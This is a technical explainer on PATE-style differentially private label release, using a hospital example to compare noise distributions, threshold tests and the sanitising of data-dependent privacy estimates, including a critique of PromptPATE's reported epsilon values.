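If all 1,000 answers came from votes of 240 to 10, the total would be ε = 0.50 instead of 6.0. Of this, 0.40 comes from the δ term in the conversion rule and only 0.10 from the answers themselves. Papernot and colleagues found savings of a similar size on real votes. Two of their runs on Glyph, a dataset of printed characters, had ε = 0.84 and 2.03 under the data-dependent analysis, where standard composition would give about 8 to 10. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani credit this analysis, along with declining to answer when votes are indecisive, with making PATE practical beyond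 small benchmarks. However, the lower figure depends on the private votes, so publishing it could itself reveal information about them.

### Choosing the amount of noise

With data-dependent analysis, adding noise can raise the privacy cost, whereas in most uses of differential privacy it always lowers it. More noise lowers λ/σ² but also raises q, and for a one-sided vote the increase in q has the larger effect.

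The table shows this for 250 teachers and two labels, with privacy costs at order 7. The last column gives the total ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a batch of 1,000 queries, of which 900 have votes split 240 to 10 and 100 have votes split 140 to 110.

| σ | Worst-case cost | 240 to 10: chance of the wrong winner | 240 to 10: cost | 140 to 110: chance of the wrong winner | ε for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
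| 20 | 0.0175 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 14% | 3.6 |
| 40 | 0.0044 | 0.0024% | 0.000011 | 30% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.0028 | 0.057% | 0.00015 | 34% | 1.6 |
| 80 | 0.0011 | 2.1% | 0.0011 | 40% | 2.8 |

The vote of 140 to 110 has the worst-case privacy cost in every row, so its cost falls as σ rises. The privacy cost of the vote of 240 to 10 rises by a factor of about 100 between σ = 40 and σ = 80. The directly computed cost also rises, by a factor of more than 50, so the increase is not an artefact of a loose theorem. The privacy cost of the batch is lowest at a σ of about 50, but the best value would be different for a different mixture of votes.

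In this batch, the close votes are a tenth of the queries but account for about 98% of the accumulated RDP cost at σ = 40. Their labels are also the least reliable, since a label that barely won among the teachers is more likely to be wrong even before the noise is added. The threshold test is meant to screen out these queries, which lowers the privacy cost and makes the released labels more accurate on average.

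A large σ has another drawback if outsiders can send queries. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, 2024) found that someone who repeats the same query many times can reconstruct the hidden vote counts, and that more noise makes this easier, although the attack does not break the differential privacy guarantee. A hospital that asks its teachers about each input once and publishes only the labels avoids this problem.

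### Adding teachers

A larger ensemble tolerates more noise because the chance that noise overturns a vote depends only on the gap divided by σ. With its 8,526 prompted teachers, the hospital could raise σ from 40 to 1,364 and keep the same error rates for votes split in the same proportions. Under the worst-case formula, the privacy loss for a thousand answers would then be ε = 0.16, compared with 6.0 for 250 teachers at σ = 40. This bound holds whatever the votes were, so it needs no data-dependent analysis.

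The hospital can also use some of the gain for accuracy. If it had ten times as many teachers (2,500) and four times the noise (σ = 160), the worst-case privacy cost would fall by a factor of 16. A vote split in the proportions of 140 to 110 would go to the wrong label 9% of the time instead of 30%.

All this assumes that the proportions stay the same, which they will not if each teacher has too little training data. Papernot and colleagues tested ensembles of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 teachers on Glyph, which has about 65 million training images of 150 symbols. Larger ensembles gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy, but even in the largest, each teacher had 13,000 images, about a hundred times the number of records that each of the hospital's random forests had.

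Adding teachers stops helping sooner when data are scarcer. *CANAL* (2026) applies a related method to medical images, adding noise to the teachers' combined internal features instead of their votes. Its experiment divided one dataset among different numbers of teachers at ε = 8. The quality of the results rose steeply up to three teachers and then levelled off, because the noise was already low and the smaller shares of data made each teacher worse. Researchers may also be unable to choose the number of teachers. If each teacher belongs to a different hospital, the number depends on how many hospitals agree to take part.

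Adding teachers can reduce the privacy loss while making the labels less accurate. At σ = 40, a vote of 1,400 to 1,100 among 2,500 weak teachers has a smaller privacy loss than a vote of 240 to 10 among 250 good ones, because its gap is 300 rather than 230. But a label chosen by 56% of weak teachers is much more likely to be wrong than one chosen by 96% of good ones. A hospital that chose the number of teachers by ε alone would therefore divide its records among too many teachers. With prompted teachers, the equivalent mistake would be to use one record per prompt on a task where the model needs several to apply the labels correctly.

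### Laplace or Gaussian noise

Laplace noise has a sharper peak and thicker tails than Gaussian noise, so very large draws are more common. Over many answers, Laplace noise of scale 40 and Gaussian noise with σ = 40 have nearly the same worst-case privacy cost at moderate orders. They also have similar effects on a close vote. With 140 votes to 110, the wrong label wins about 32% of the time with Laplace noise and 30% with Gaussian. With 240 votes to 10, however, it wins 0.62% of the time with Laplace noise and 0.0024% with Gaussian. Since the data-dependent cost is roughly proportional to q, Gaussian noise is better for both privacy and accuracy.

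The advantage of Gaussian noise over Laplace noise grows with the number of labels, because each rival label is another chance for a large noise draw. Suppose 800 of 1,000 teachers agree and the other 200 votes are scattered over 149 other labels. With noise of scale 100, a rival label wins about 6% of the time under Laplace noise and about once in a million times under Gaussian noise.

An example in the 2018 paper overstates the advantage of Gaussian noise over Laplace noise. For a gap of 4σ, it puts q at about 10⁻⁷ for Gaussian noise and 0.018 for Laplace, a difference of more than 100,000 times. But the example ignores the fact that the leader and the rival both receive noise. The paper's own formula accounts for this and gives 0.0023 for Gaussian noise and 0.027 for Laplace, so q is only about 12 times smaller with Gaussian noise.

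The Glyph measurements do not depend on this slip. Papernot and colleagues had 1,000 teachers answer 4,000 queries at a range of noise scales and compared the released labels with the true ones. At any given accuracy, GNMax had the lower ε. Part of this advantage may come from the accounting. The 2016 analysis bounds the worst-case privacy loss from Laplace noise of scale b at 2λ/b², twice the Gaussian figure for the same scale, and a sharper calculation for Laplace noise would remove most of that difference.

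*Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested a family of noise distributions with an adjustable shape β, where 1 gives Laplace noise, 2 gives Gaussian noise, and higher values give still thinner tails. The tests used the original 2016 votes on two sets of digit images, from 250 teachers choosing among ten labels. At equal ε, the released labels were about equally accurate for every shape from β = 1 to about 2.5, and slightly less accurate above that.

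Differences in the set-up explain most of the disagreement:

- **Accounting.** Rinberg and colleagues used worst-case accounting, so a shape that overturned fewer votes got no credit for it in ε. On Glyph, the data-dependent analysis rewarded a smaller q directly.
- **Noise.** Their noise scales went no higher than 7 votes. Noise that small almost never overturns a clear majority of 250 teachers, whatever its shape, so the released labels are about as accurate as the teachers. It is also too little for a large release, since 1,000 GNMax answers at σ = 7 would cost ε of about 51 in the worst case.
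- **Labels.** They had ten labels to Glyph's 150, so there were fewer rivals for a large draw to favour.

Their simulations support this reading. The researchers generated votes from 1,000 teachers in which the runner-up was close behind the leader, and measured how often the noisy vote picked the leader. Gaussian noise beat Laplace noise, and the shape of the noise mattered more with 25 labels than with two. With two labels, a β just below 2 did slightly better than Gaussian noise.

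Rinberg and colleagues found that, for a single answer at ε = 1.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Laplace noise had the thinnest tails of all the noise distributions they tried. The Gaussian needs a larger scale to meet such a small δ, but this disadvantage shrinks over many answers because the δ term enters only once.

Laplace noise also gives a guarantee with δ = 0, which the standard analysis of GNMax cannot provide. Lebensold and colleagues showed that Gaussian noise can give one too when the counts have a fixed range, as vote counts do. For 250 teachers, two labels and σ = 40, their result gives ε = 0.16 for one answer, about the same as the 0.17 that the usual method gives at δ = 10⁻⁵. For ten answers, adding the values gives 1.6, against 0.54 for the usual method, so the result is useful only for very small releases. A hospital releasing hundreds of labels should use Gaussian noise, especially when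 each answer has many possible labels.

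## Withholding answers when the teachers disagree

In the batch of 1,000 queries above, nearly all of the privacy loss at σ = 40 came from the 100 close votes, so the hospital would do better to leave those inputs unlabelled. In their 2018 paper, Papernot and colleagues added a rule for this, Confident-GNMax, which PromptPATE also uses.

### The algorithm and its price

For each input, the hospital sets a threshold T and two noise scales, and the procedure has three steps:

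1. Take the vote count of the leading label, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ1, and compare the result with T.
2. If the noisy count is at least T, run GNMax with noise σ2 and release the winning label.
3. If it is below T, release no label. The student discards the input.

In symbols, the output for input x is

$$\begin{cases}\arg\max_j\{n_j(x)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma_2^2)\} & \text{if }\ \max_j n_j(x)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma_1^2)\ \ge\ T,\\[2pt] \text{no label} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

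The second step draws fresh noise for every count, so a label that passed the test can still lose the vote.

The test needs noise because a refusal can reveal as much as a label. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 250 teachers choose the leading label and the threshold is exactly 200. If one patient's record changes its teacher's vote, the count falls to 199 and the input is left out of the published dataset. Someone who knows the list of inputs and all the other records could work out that teacher's vote from the input's absence.

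Moving one vote changes the leading count by at most one, so by the formula for a single noisy count, each test adds λ/(2σ1²) to the privacy loss at order λ. This happens for every input the hospital submits, including those it refuses. The vote adds at most λ/σ2², or less under the data-dependent analysis, and only when an input passes the test. As Papernot and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *Privacy and machine learning*, the privacy budget now covers both selecting queries and answering them.

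Papernot and colleagues used T = 200, σ1 = 150 and σ2 = 40 for handwritten digits, also with 250 teachers. If the hospital copies these settings, each test adds a privacy loss of 7/45,000 (about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴) at order 7. This is 14 times the loss from answering when the vote is 240 to 10, and 1/28 of the loss from answering when the vote is 140 to 110. Over 1,000 inputs, the tests alone give ε = 1.03 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

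### Why the test gets so much noise

Noise of 150 votes seems very large for a count that cannot exceed 250. With it, the hospital answers only 61% of the queries on which the teachers vote 240 to 10, and still answers 34% of those on which they vote 140 to 110.

Papernot and colleagues chose a σ1 far above σ2 because the test runs on every query, before anyone knows whether the teachers agree, and a test with little noise would use up the privacy budget it was meant to save. The vote runs only on queries that pass the test. Most of these should have a clear winner, so the data-dependent analysis gives a small privacy loss for the answer even with little noise.

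The table shows this for the hospital, with T = 200, σ2 = 40 and privacy losses at order 7. The last column gives the total privacy loss per label released, assuming that 40% of the inputs have votes of 140 to 110 and the rest have votes of 240 to 10. Without any test, the loss per label is 1.76 × 10⁻³.

| σ1 | Cost of one test | 240 to 10 passes | 140 to 110 passes | Cost per released label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
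| 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 84% | 7% | 4.35 × 10⁻³ |
| 75 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 70% | 21% | 1.97 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 66% | 27% | 1.66 × 10⁻³ |
| 150 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 61% | 34% | 1.52 × 10⁻³ |
| 300 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 55% | 42% | 1.56 × 10⁻³ |

With σ1 equal to σ2, the test separates votes where the teachers agree from votes where they disagree well, but the privacy loss per label is two and a half times what it is with no test. The loss per label is lowest at a σ1 of about 175, where it is only about 14% lower than with no test. Beyond that point the test becomes so noisy that it hardly differs from refusing inputs at random.

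Papernot and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.6 to 0.8 times the number of teachers. They wanted queries whose leading label has less than half of the votes to be unlikely to pass, but enough queries with strong agreement to get through. "Unlikely" is a loose description at the hospital's settings, where a query with a leading count of 125 passes 31% of the time.

A higher threshold favours clear majorities more strongly, but more inputs fail the test. A vote of 240 to 10 is 1.4 times as likely to pass as a vote of 140 to 110 at T = 125, 1.8 times as likely at T = 200, and 2.4 times as likely at T = 300. But at T = 300, the hospital would have to test about three inputs for every easy label it released.

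### How many close votes make the test worthwhile

Let p be the share of close votes among the inputs. An easy vote passes the test with probability a and a close one with probability b, an easy answer costs e and a close one c, and each test costs t. Setting the cost per released label with the test equal to the cost without it, and cancelling, leaves a short condition. The test saves privacy when

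$$p(1-p)\,(a-b)\,(c-e)\;>\;t.$$

For the hospital, a − b is 0.26 and c − e is 4.4 × 10⁻³, so p(1 − p) must exceed 0.137, which means p must be between about 16% and 84%. Below 16%, there are too few answers with a high privacy loss to avoid. Above 84%, nearly all answers have a high privacy loss, so the test has few others to select.

In the earlier batch, 10% of votes were close, so the test would have raised the privacy loss per label from 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ and left the hospital with about 580 labels instead of 1,000. But it would also have reduced the share of close votes among the released labels from 10% to 6%, and the share of labels that the noise overturns from about 3% to 1.8%. A hospital that cares more about clean labels than about ε might accept that, but it could get the same improvement with less privacy loss by adding teachers.

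With a large ensemble, the test can save privacy even when few votes are close. Papernot and colleagues used 5,000 teachers for Glyph, a dataset of printed characters, and in one run they set T = 3,500, σ1 = 1,500 and σ2 = 100. Each test then has a privacy loss of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ at order 7, which is 1/450 of the worst-case loss from an answer. If the easy votes are 4,800 to 200 and the close ones 2,550 to 2,450, the test reduces the total privacy loss once about 0.4% of the votes are close.

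This comes from the ratio of the two noise scales. As long as answers to close votes have the worst-case privacy loss, a test's privacy loss is σ2²/(2σ1²) times that of such an answer, at any Rényi order. With 5,000 teachers, vote noise of σ2 = 100 is 2% of the ensemble, so the hospital can make the test noise σ1 fifteen times larger and still tell good queries from bad. With 250 teachers, σ2 has to be about 16% of the ensemble to keep the privacy loss from answers acceptable, which leaves little room for a larger σ1.

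A larger ensemble also has fewer close votes. With 5,000 teachers and σ2 = 100, an answer incurs the worst-case privacy loss at order 7 only when the leader is fewer than about 345 votes ahead. The privacy loss from answering on a vote of 2,800 to 2,200, which has the same proportions as 140 to 110, is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. That is hardly more than the loss from the test, so running the test only to screen out such votes would never reduce the total privacy loss.

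### Ensembles of about 200 prompts

Most prompted ensembles are closer in size to the hospital's 250 forests than to Glyph's 5,000 networks. For PromptPATE, Duan and colleagues reversed the 2018 advice on the two noise scales, setting σ1 to 1 vote and σ2 to 20 for film reviews on GPT-3. The small σ1 makes the test almost exact, so every vote that clears the threshold of 180 out of 200 has a gap of about 160 or more, and releasing the answer uses very little of the privacy budget.

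A test with σ1 = 1 has a worst-case privacy loss of λ/2 per query. Over 500 queries, that converts to an ε of about 370 at δ = 10⁻⁶, compared with the reported 0.178. Duan and colleagues state that rejected queries add to the privacy loss, so the reported figure must come from a method that calculates the test's loss from the actual vote counts. That method can give a small ε only if no leading count came near the threshold. An input with exactly 180 votes for its leading label passes 50% of the time, but only 16% of the time if removing one patient's record takes away a vote. Seeing that label published would multiply an attacker's odds that the record was used by about 3.2, while ε = 0.178 allows at most 1.2.

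The stated ε therefore holds only if no input had a leading count within about five votes of 180. This seems unlikely over several hundred inputs, particularly on trec, the question-type task. The same threshold and noise applied there, and even the noiseless vote was right only 57.6% of the time. The attacks on PromptPATE students did no better than guessing, so the practical leak is probably small, but the proof is weaker than the published ε implies.

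The 2018 advice does not work for an ensemble of this size. If the 200 prompts had σ1 = 120, which is the hospital's setting scaled down, 500 tests would give ε = 1.0 at δ = 10⁻⁶. For the tests alone to give ε = 0.178, σ1 would have to be about 660. A unanimous vote would then pass 51% of the time and a 100 to 100 vote 45% of the time, so the test would barely distinguish them. Dropping the test does not work either if any votes are close, because a single close answer at σ2 = 20 gives ε = 0.37.

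An ensemble of about 200 prompts therefore cannot reach an ε of 0.2 by screening its queries. The teachers would have to agree on nearly every input before screening, and the hospital can influence that more by choosing suitable inputs and writing better prompts than by adjusting T and σ1.

More prompts would help far more than better settings. If the hospital used all 8,526 one-prompt teachers and kept σ1 at 60% of the number of teachers, the privacy loss from 10,000 tests would be ε = 0.09 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This would take more computation, including on the inputs the hospital refuses.

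### The 2018 experiments

Papernot and colleagues tested Confident-GNMax on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Adult (census records) and Glyph. The first three had 250 teachers each, and Glyph had 5,000. The votes for the first three came from the 2016 paper. The value of δ was 10⁻⁵ for MNIST and Adult, 10⁻⁶ for SVHN and 10⁻⁸ for Glyph. LNMax is the original rule with Laplace noise. The baseline is a model trained directly on the private data.

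| Dataset | Rule | Labels released | ε | Student accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LNMax | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | LNMax | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | Confident-GNMax (T = 200, σ1 = 150, σ2 = 40) | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | LNMax | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | LNMax | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | Confident-GNMax (T = 300, σ1 = 200, σ2 = 40) | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
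| Adult | LNMax | 500 | 2.66 | 83.0% | 85.0% |
| Adult | Confident-GNMax (T = 300, σ1 = 200, σ2 = 40) | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Glyph | LNMax | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Confident-GNMax (T = 1,000, σ1 = 500, σ2 = 100) | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Glyph | Interactive-GNMax (two rounds) | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% | 82.2% |

The new rule lowered ε and raised accuracy on every dataset. On SVHN, the teachers released about six times as many labels as they did under LNMax for nearly the same ε, and the student's accuracy rose by almost nine percentage points.

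For SVHN and Adult, the threshold is 300, although there are only 250 teachers. The rule still works because the noise has a standard deviation of 200 votes, so a unanimous vote passes 40% of the time and a leading count of 140 passes 21% of the time. For Glyph, the threshold is only a fifth of the number of teachers, so a query fails mainly when the votes are scattered over many of the 150 characters. None of these thresholds is in the paper's recommended range of 0.6 to 0.8 times the number of teachers. They all came from a grid search, which suggests that the best threshold depends heavily on the task.

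The text reports 73.5% accuracy on Glyph at ε = 1.02, but the results table reports 75.5% at ε = 2.03. The conference version by Papernot and colleagues has the same mismatch. The table is the better source because its 10,762 labels fit the statement in the text that about 1,300 of 12,000 queries went unanswered, and the appendix gives an expected ε of 2.07 for the same settings.

The table does not show how much of the improvement came from the test, because Confident-GNMax also differs from LNMax in its noise and accounting, and no row has GNMax without a threshold. Papernot and Goodfellow plot GNMax with and without the test and report a smaller total privacy loss with it, at comparable student performance.

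The MNIST run gives some idea of how well the filter worked with a small ensemble. The student submitted 640 inputs, of which the teachers should answer 283 on average, for a total expected RDP of 1.18 at order 14. The tests account for 0.20 of that and the answers for the rest, which is about 0.0035 per answer, or 40% of the worst case. If the test had let through only votes with a clear winner, the answers would have added almost nothing to the total, so a large share of the close votes must have passed.

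On Glyph, the researchers compared two settings of the test using the votes on 25,000 queries. Both had σ1 = 1,500. The "moderate" check had T = 3,500 and the "aggressive" one had T = 5,000, which is the whole ensemble. The formula for the test gives these chances of passing:

| Votes for the leading label (of 5,000) | Moderate check | Aggressive check |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 84% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 63% | 25% |
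| 3,000 | 37% | 9% |
| 2,500 | 25% | 5% |

The aggressive check removes nearly all the queries with poor agreement, but it also removes half of the unanimous ones, which could have been answered with almost no privacy loss. The moderate check answers many queries on which only 50% to 70% of the teachers agree. This does little harm to privacy, since with σ2 = 100 a lead of several hundred votes is enough to keep the privacy loss small, but it may do more harm to the accuracy of the labels.

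The filter improved the labels as well as the privacy accounting. In some experiments, Papernot and colleagues trained students on equal numbers of private and non-private labels, and the private labels almost always produced the better student. The noise cannot explain this, so the private labels probably helped because they came only from inputs on which the teachers were confident. This selection also skews the dataset towards easy inputs, which may matter more for some students than for others.

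The Glyph student was still about seven points behind the baseline. Papernot and colleagues suspected that the data was the cause, since some characters are five times as common as others and at least 10% of the images have the wrong label. A shortage of private labels does not fully explain the gap, because a student trained on 200,000 queries reached only 77% accuracy.

### Asking only where the student needs help

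Confident-GNMax doesn't take the student's predictions into account. If a student already labels an input correctly and confidently, the teachers' label adds little to its training but still uses some of the hospital's privacy budget. Papernot and colleagues therefore also proposed Interactive-GNMax, which compares the teachers' votes with the student's predictions.

The student first gives its probability p_j(x) for each label. With M teachers, M·p_j(x) is the number of votes that label j would get if the teachers voted in line with the student. The test then looks at the largest excess of real votes over these expected votes:

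$$\max_j\{n_j(x)-M\,p_j(x)\}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma_1^2)\;\ge\;T.$$

If the excess passes the check, the teachers vote as usual. If it fails and the student's highest probability is above a set level γ, the student keeps its own prediction as the label. Otherwise the input gets no label.

Changing one vote still changes the tested number by at most one, so the test has the same privacy loss as before. Using the student's predictions adds no privacy loss because they come from labels that are already private. Suppose 240 of the hospital's 250 teachers choose "readmitted". If the student gives "readmitted" a probability of 0.9, the predicted count is 225 votes and the excess is 15. If the student gives it a probability of 0.2, the predicted count is 50 and the excess is 190.

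Papernot and colleagues say that running the test before the student may keep its own answer ensures that a confident but wrong student is not confirmed in its mistake. The test is so noisy that this order makes that outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out. In their second Glyph round, the threshold T was 3,500 and the noise in the test had a standard deviation σ1 of 2,000. If 4,800 of the 5,000 teachers choose the right label and the student gives it a probability of 0.05, the excess is 4,800 − 250 = 4,550 votes, which passes the test 70% of the time. In the other 30%, a student confident enough in its wrong label would train on it again.

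Interactive-GNMax needs a student that can already make useful predictions, so the Glyph experiment had two rounds. In the first, Confident-GNMax answered about 3,400 of 6,000 queries at an ε of about 0.59. A student trained on those labels then submitted 10,000 more queries through Interactive-GNMax. After both rounds, the total ε was 0.84 and the student's accuracy was 73.2%. Confident-GNMax alone gave an accuracy 2.3 points higher, but at ε = 2.03.

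The results table lists 4,341 answered queries for this run, but the text gives 10,422. The larger figure may include inputs on which the student kept its own label, which do not involve a vote. Papernot and colleagues report that the tests used between a third and a half of the privacy budget in these experiments, so tests that used less of it would lower ε noticeably.

### Cheaper refusals

Confident-GNMax uses some of the privacy budget to test every input, even when it refuses to answer. The sparse vector technique, a standard tool in differential privacy, avoids this when one of the two outcomes is rare. In the textbook version, the publisher adds noise once to the threshold and separately to each count. Each count that passes uses a fixed amount of the budget, and counts that fail use none. After each pass, the publisher draws new noise for the threshold.

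Papernot and colleagues concluded that this technique did not seem to help, because their teachers answer a constant fraction of the queries. A rough calculation supports them. The textbook version uses Laplace noise. If that noise has the same total variance as the noise in an ordinary Gaussian test, each pass adds 40 times as much privacy loss as one such test. The technique therefore reduces the total loss only if fewer than one input in 40 passes. At the hospital's settings, between 34% and 61% of inputs pass.

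The publisher can also reverse the technique so that only refusals add to the privacy loss. On Glyph, the teachers refused about 10% of the queries, so the loss would still have been four times that of the plain test. Versions with Gaussian noise have different constants, but in all of them the loss grows with the number of outcomes that count towards it.

Papernot and colleagues also point to a 2017 analysis by Mark Bun, Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman, which comes closer to their setting. It applies when most counts are either very high or very low. The publisher sets two thresholds, and only the counts that fall between them use up the privacy budget. This would suit an ensemble whose teachers are either nearly unanimous or badly split. The gap between the thresholds has to be many times the noise, though, which leaves little room when there are only a few hundred teachers.

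Cohen and colleagues say that newer, data-dependent methods for prompted ensembles can allow orders of magnitude more queries for the same privacy budget, partly by making steps that release nothing "free". With one such method, target charging, a publisher chooses in advance which outcomes count, such as the release of a label, and the total privacy loss depends on how often those outcomes occur.

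They also describe individual charging, in which each released label adds only to the privacy loss of the teachers that voted for it. In the standard accounting, each label adds to the loss of all the hospital's patients. Individual charging is most useful when the teachers differ a lot, for example when each one holds a single patient's records. A patient whose teacher seldom agrees with the majority then uses much less of the privacy budget than the others.

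Cohen and colleagues also propose a simple stand-in for differential privacy, which is to release a label only if at least T teachers voted for it, with T on the order of log(1/δ)/ε. For one label at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, T is about 115 votes, up to a constant factor. T does not depend on the number of teachers, so 115 votes are nearly half of 250 teachers but about 1% of 8,526. A threshold of 0.6 to 0.8 of the teachers, by contrast, is meant to avoid answers that are unreliable and use a lot of the privacy budget, and a hospital with thousands of prompts could set it much lower without losing the privacy guarantee.

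These techniques save the most privacy budget when few inputs get an answer, and a hospital with a language model can arrange for that. The bare model makes predictions without any private records, so it could serve as the student in Interactive-GNMax before the hospital has released any labels. The teachers would then answer mainly where the records had changed their prediction. Those are the only labels worth spending privacy budget on, and on an easy task there should be few of them.

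Suppose the hospital uses its 8,526 teachers to test 10,000 inputs, with a total noise of 1,500 votes and a required excess of 5,000 votes. Noise alone would let through about 35 inputs. If the teachers really differ from the bare model on another 65, the sparse vector technique counts 100 passes towards the privacy loss, which is ε = 0.20 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Ordinary Gaussian tests with the same noise would have a privacy loss of 0.32, and the difference would grow with the number of inputs. Papernot and colleagues did not try this combination. The resulting dataset would be small and contain only inputs on which the bare model was wrong or unsure, so the hospital would have to add the bare model's own labels for the rest before training a student on it.

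## What the reported privacy figure covers

Using the actual vote counts lowered the hospital's ε for 1,000 clear answers from 6.0 to 0.50, but the hospital has to compute the lower figure from its patients' records. Suppose that removing one patient's record would make the teacher trained on it switch sides on every input, changing each vote from 240 to 10 into 239 to 11. The ε for the batch would then be 0.508 instead of 0.496. The published labels would almost certainly be the same, but someone who knows all the other records could compute both values and tell from the published one whether the patient's record was included. Rounding to two decimal places would not hide the difference, since the values round to 0.50 and 0.51.

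A reported ε that depends on a record and contains no noise is not itself differentially private, however small it is. Papernot and colleagues raise this problem in their 2018 paper and give a remedy in an appendix.

### Adding noise to ε

The natural fix is to add noise to the total privacy loss before publishing it. The difficulty is deciding how much noise to add, which depends on how much one record can change the total. Each answer adds at most λ/σ² to the total, but one record can change the total by more than that because it can change its teacher's vote on every input.

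For 250 teachers, σ = 40 and Rényi order 7, moving one vote changes the privacy loss of one answer by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.3 over 1,000 answers. If the teachers split 240 to 10 on every answer, the total privacy loss for those 1,000 answers is only 0.011. Noise large enough to hide a change of 0.3 would be much larger than that total.

In that batch, moving one vote on every input really changes the total by only about 0.0016. But the hospital cannot scale the noise to this number (the local sensitivity) either, because it also depends on the votes, and the amount of noise would give them away. Papernot and colleagues use a compromise called smooth sensitivity, which Kobbi Nissim, Sofya Raskhodnikova and Adam Smith introduced in 2007. The hospital would proceed as follows:

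1. Add up the data-dependent costs of all the answers at one order λ.
2. For each answer, work out how much its cost could change if one vote moved. One move changes the gap between two labels by at most 2, which limits the change in q, the chance that the leading label loses.
3. Repeat this for imaginary votes that differ from the real ones by one move, two moves and so on, taking the worst case each time. For a clear majority, the worst case moves votes from the leader to the runner-up.
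4. At each distance d, add up the results over all answers and multiply by e^(−βd), so that distant votes count for less. The largest product is the smooth sensitivity.
5. Add Gaussian noise to the total from step 1, with a standard deviation of σ_SS times the smooth sensitivity.

In symbols, with LS_i as the possible change in the cost of answer i, the smooth sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{SS}=\max_{d\ge 0}\; e^{-\beta d}\sum_i \max_{D'\,:\,\mathrm{dist}(D,D')\le d}\mathrm{LS}_i(D').$$

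For the hospital's batch with β = 0.057, the smooth sensitivity is about 0.013, which is eight times the local sensitivity but far below 0.3. Because of the discount, moving one vote changes the smooth sensitivity by a factor of at most e^β, so the amount of noise reveals little about the votes.

Publishing the noisy total has its own privacy cost, which the hospital must add to ε. At order λ it is

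$$\frac{\lambda e^{2\beta}}{\sigma_{SS}^2}+\frac{\beta\lambda-\tfrac12\ln(1-2\lambda\beta)}{\lambda-1},\qquad \lambda<\frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

The first part is the usual privacy loss from adding Gaussian noise. The second part is the additional loss that arises because the amount of noise still varies slightly with the votes.

### What the remedy costs

On MNIST, with β = 0.0329 and σ_SS = 6.23, publishing the total adds 0.52 to the RDP value of 1.18 at order 14, which raises ε from 2.00 to 2.52. The worked example divides the δ term by 14, but the paper's conversion rule divides it by 13, which gives 2.07 and 2.59 instead. The table gives the results for all five runs. The raw figures are expected values, so they differ slightly from the paper's main results.

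| Run | Raw ε | Sanitised ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Sanitised ε plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.00 | 2.52 | 0.385 | 3.29 |
| SVHN | 4.96 | 5.45 | 0.350 | 6.15 |
| Adult | 1.68 | 2.09 | 0.263 | 2.62 |
| Glyph, Confident-GNMax | 2.07 | 2.29 | 0.152 | 2.59 |
| Glyph, Interactive-GNMax | 0.837 | 1.00 | 0.081 | 1.16 |

The sanitised averages are 10% to 26% higher than the raw estimates, which fits Papernot and colleagues' description of the overhead as less than 50%. But the noise is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the hospital would publish a figure below the real one. A careful publisher would add a margin to guard against this, and a margin of two standard deviations raises the overhead to about 65% for MNIST and 56% for Adult. Readers cannot work out the margin themselves, because the standard deviation depends on the private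 votes and the hospital cannot publish it without further analysis.

The paper's abstract advertises ε < 1.0, which matches the raw figure of 0.837 for Interactive-GNMax. After sanitising, the average is 1.00.

Even a sanitised figure gives a weaker guarantee than differential privacy, which covers every possible pair of neighbouring datasets. The data-dependent analysis covers only pairs that include the hospital's own dataset. The hospital therefore cannot promise a patient ε = 0.50 before it has collected the records and counted the votes.

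Wang describes PATE systems that set a budget in advance and stop when the data-dependent total reaches it. The number of labels released then depends on the votes, so it can still leak information about a patient. Someone who knows the other records could compute where the hospital would have stopped with and without that patient, and compare both results with the number actually released.

### The figures for PromptPATE

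The ε values of 0.178 to 0.281 that Duan and colleagues report for PromptPATE on GPT-3 cannot have gone through this remedy. For film reviews, the test had a threshold of 180 out of 200 votes and a noise of one vote. Reaching ε = 0.178 at δ = 10⁻⁶ requires an order λ of about 79 or higher, since the δ term alone is 13.8/(λ − 1). At that order β must be below 0.0064, so the remedy discounts vote counts 20 moves away by at most 12%.

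Twenty moves can take a unanimous vote down to the threshold, where a single test has a true privacy loss of at least 1.1 at this order. At least one of those moves must therefore raise the loss by at least 0.057. Over 200 such inputs, the smooth sensitivity is at least 10. Noise on that scale would make a published ε of 0.178 meaningless.

The reported figure of 0.178 describes how much those particular votes would reveal, according to people who could see them. A reader of the released prompt can't rely on it as a limit. The limit for any votes is the threshold test's worst-case ε of about 370.

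The hospital can avoid this by using enough teachers to rely on the worst-case formula. The ε of 0.16 for its 8,526 prompts comes from that formula, so it would not need sanitising, provided that the hospital fixed the number of inputs and the noise beforehand.

### Settings chosen by looking at the votes

The proof also assumes that the hospital chose T, σ1 and σ2 without looking at the private votes. Papernot and colleagues found their values by grid search, and for the first round on Glyph they searched for the settings with the best privacy at about 3,400 answers. They admit that they could see all the data when they chose some of the constants for the smooth sensitivity analysis, and that this makes their results somewhat optimistic. The PromptPATE thresholds differ from task to task, between 320 and 390 out of 400 for Claude, so Duan and colleagues probably also looked at votes or results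 before choosing them.

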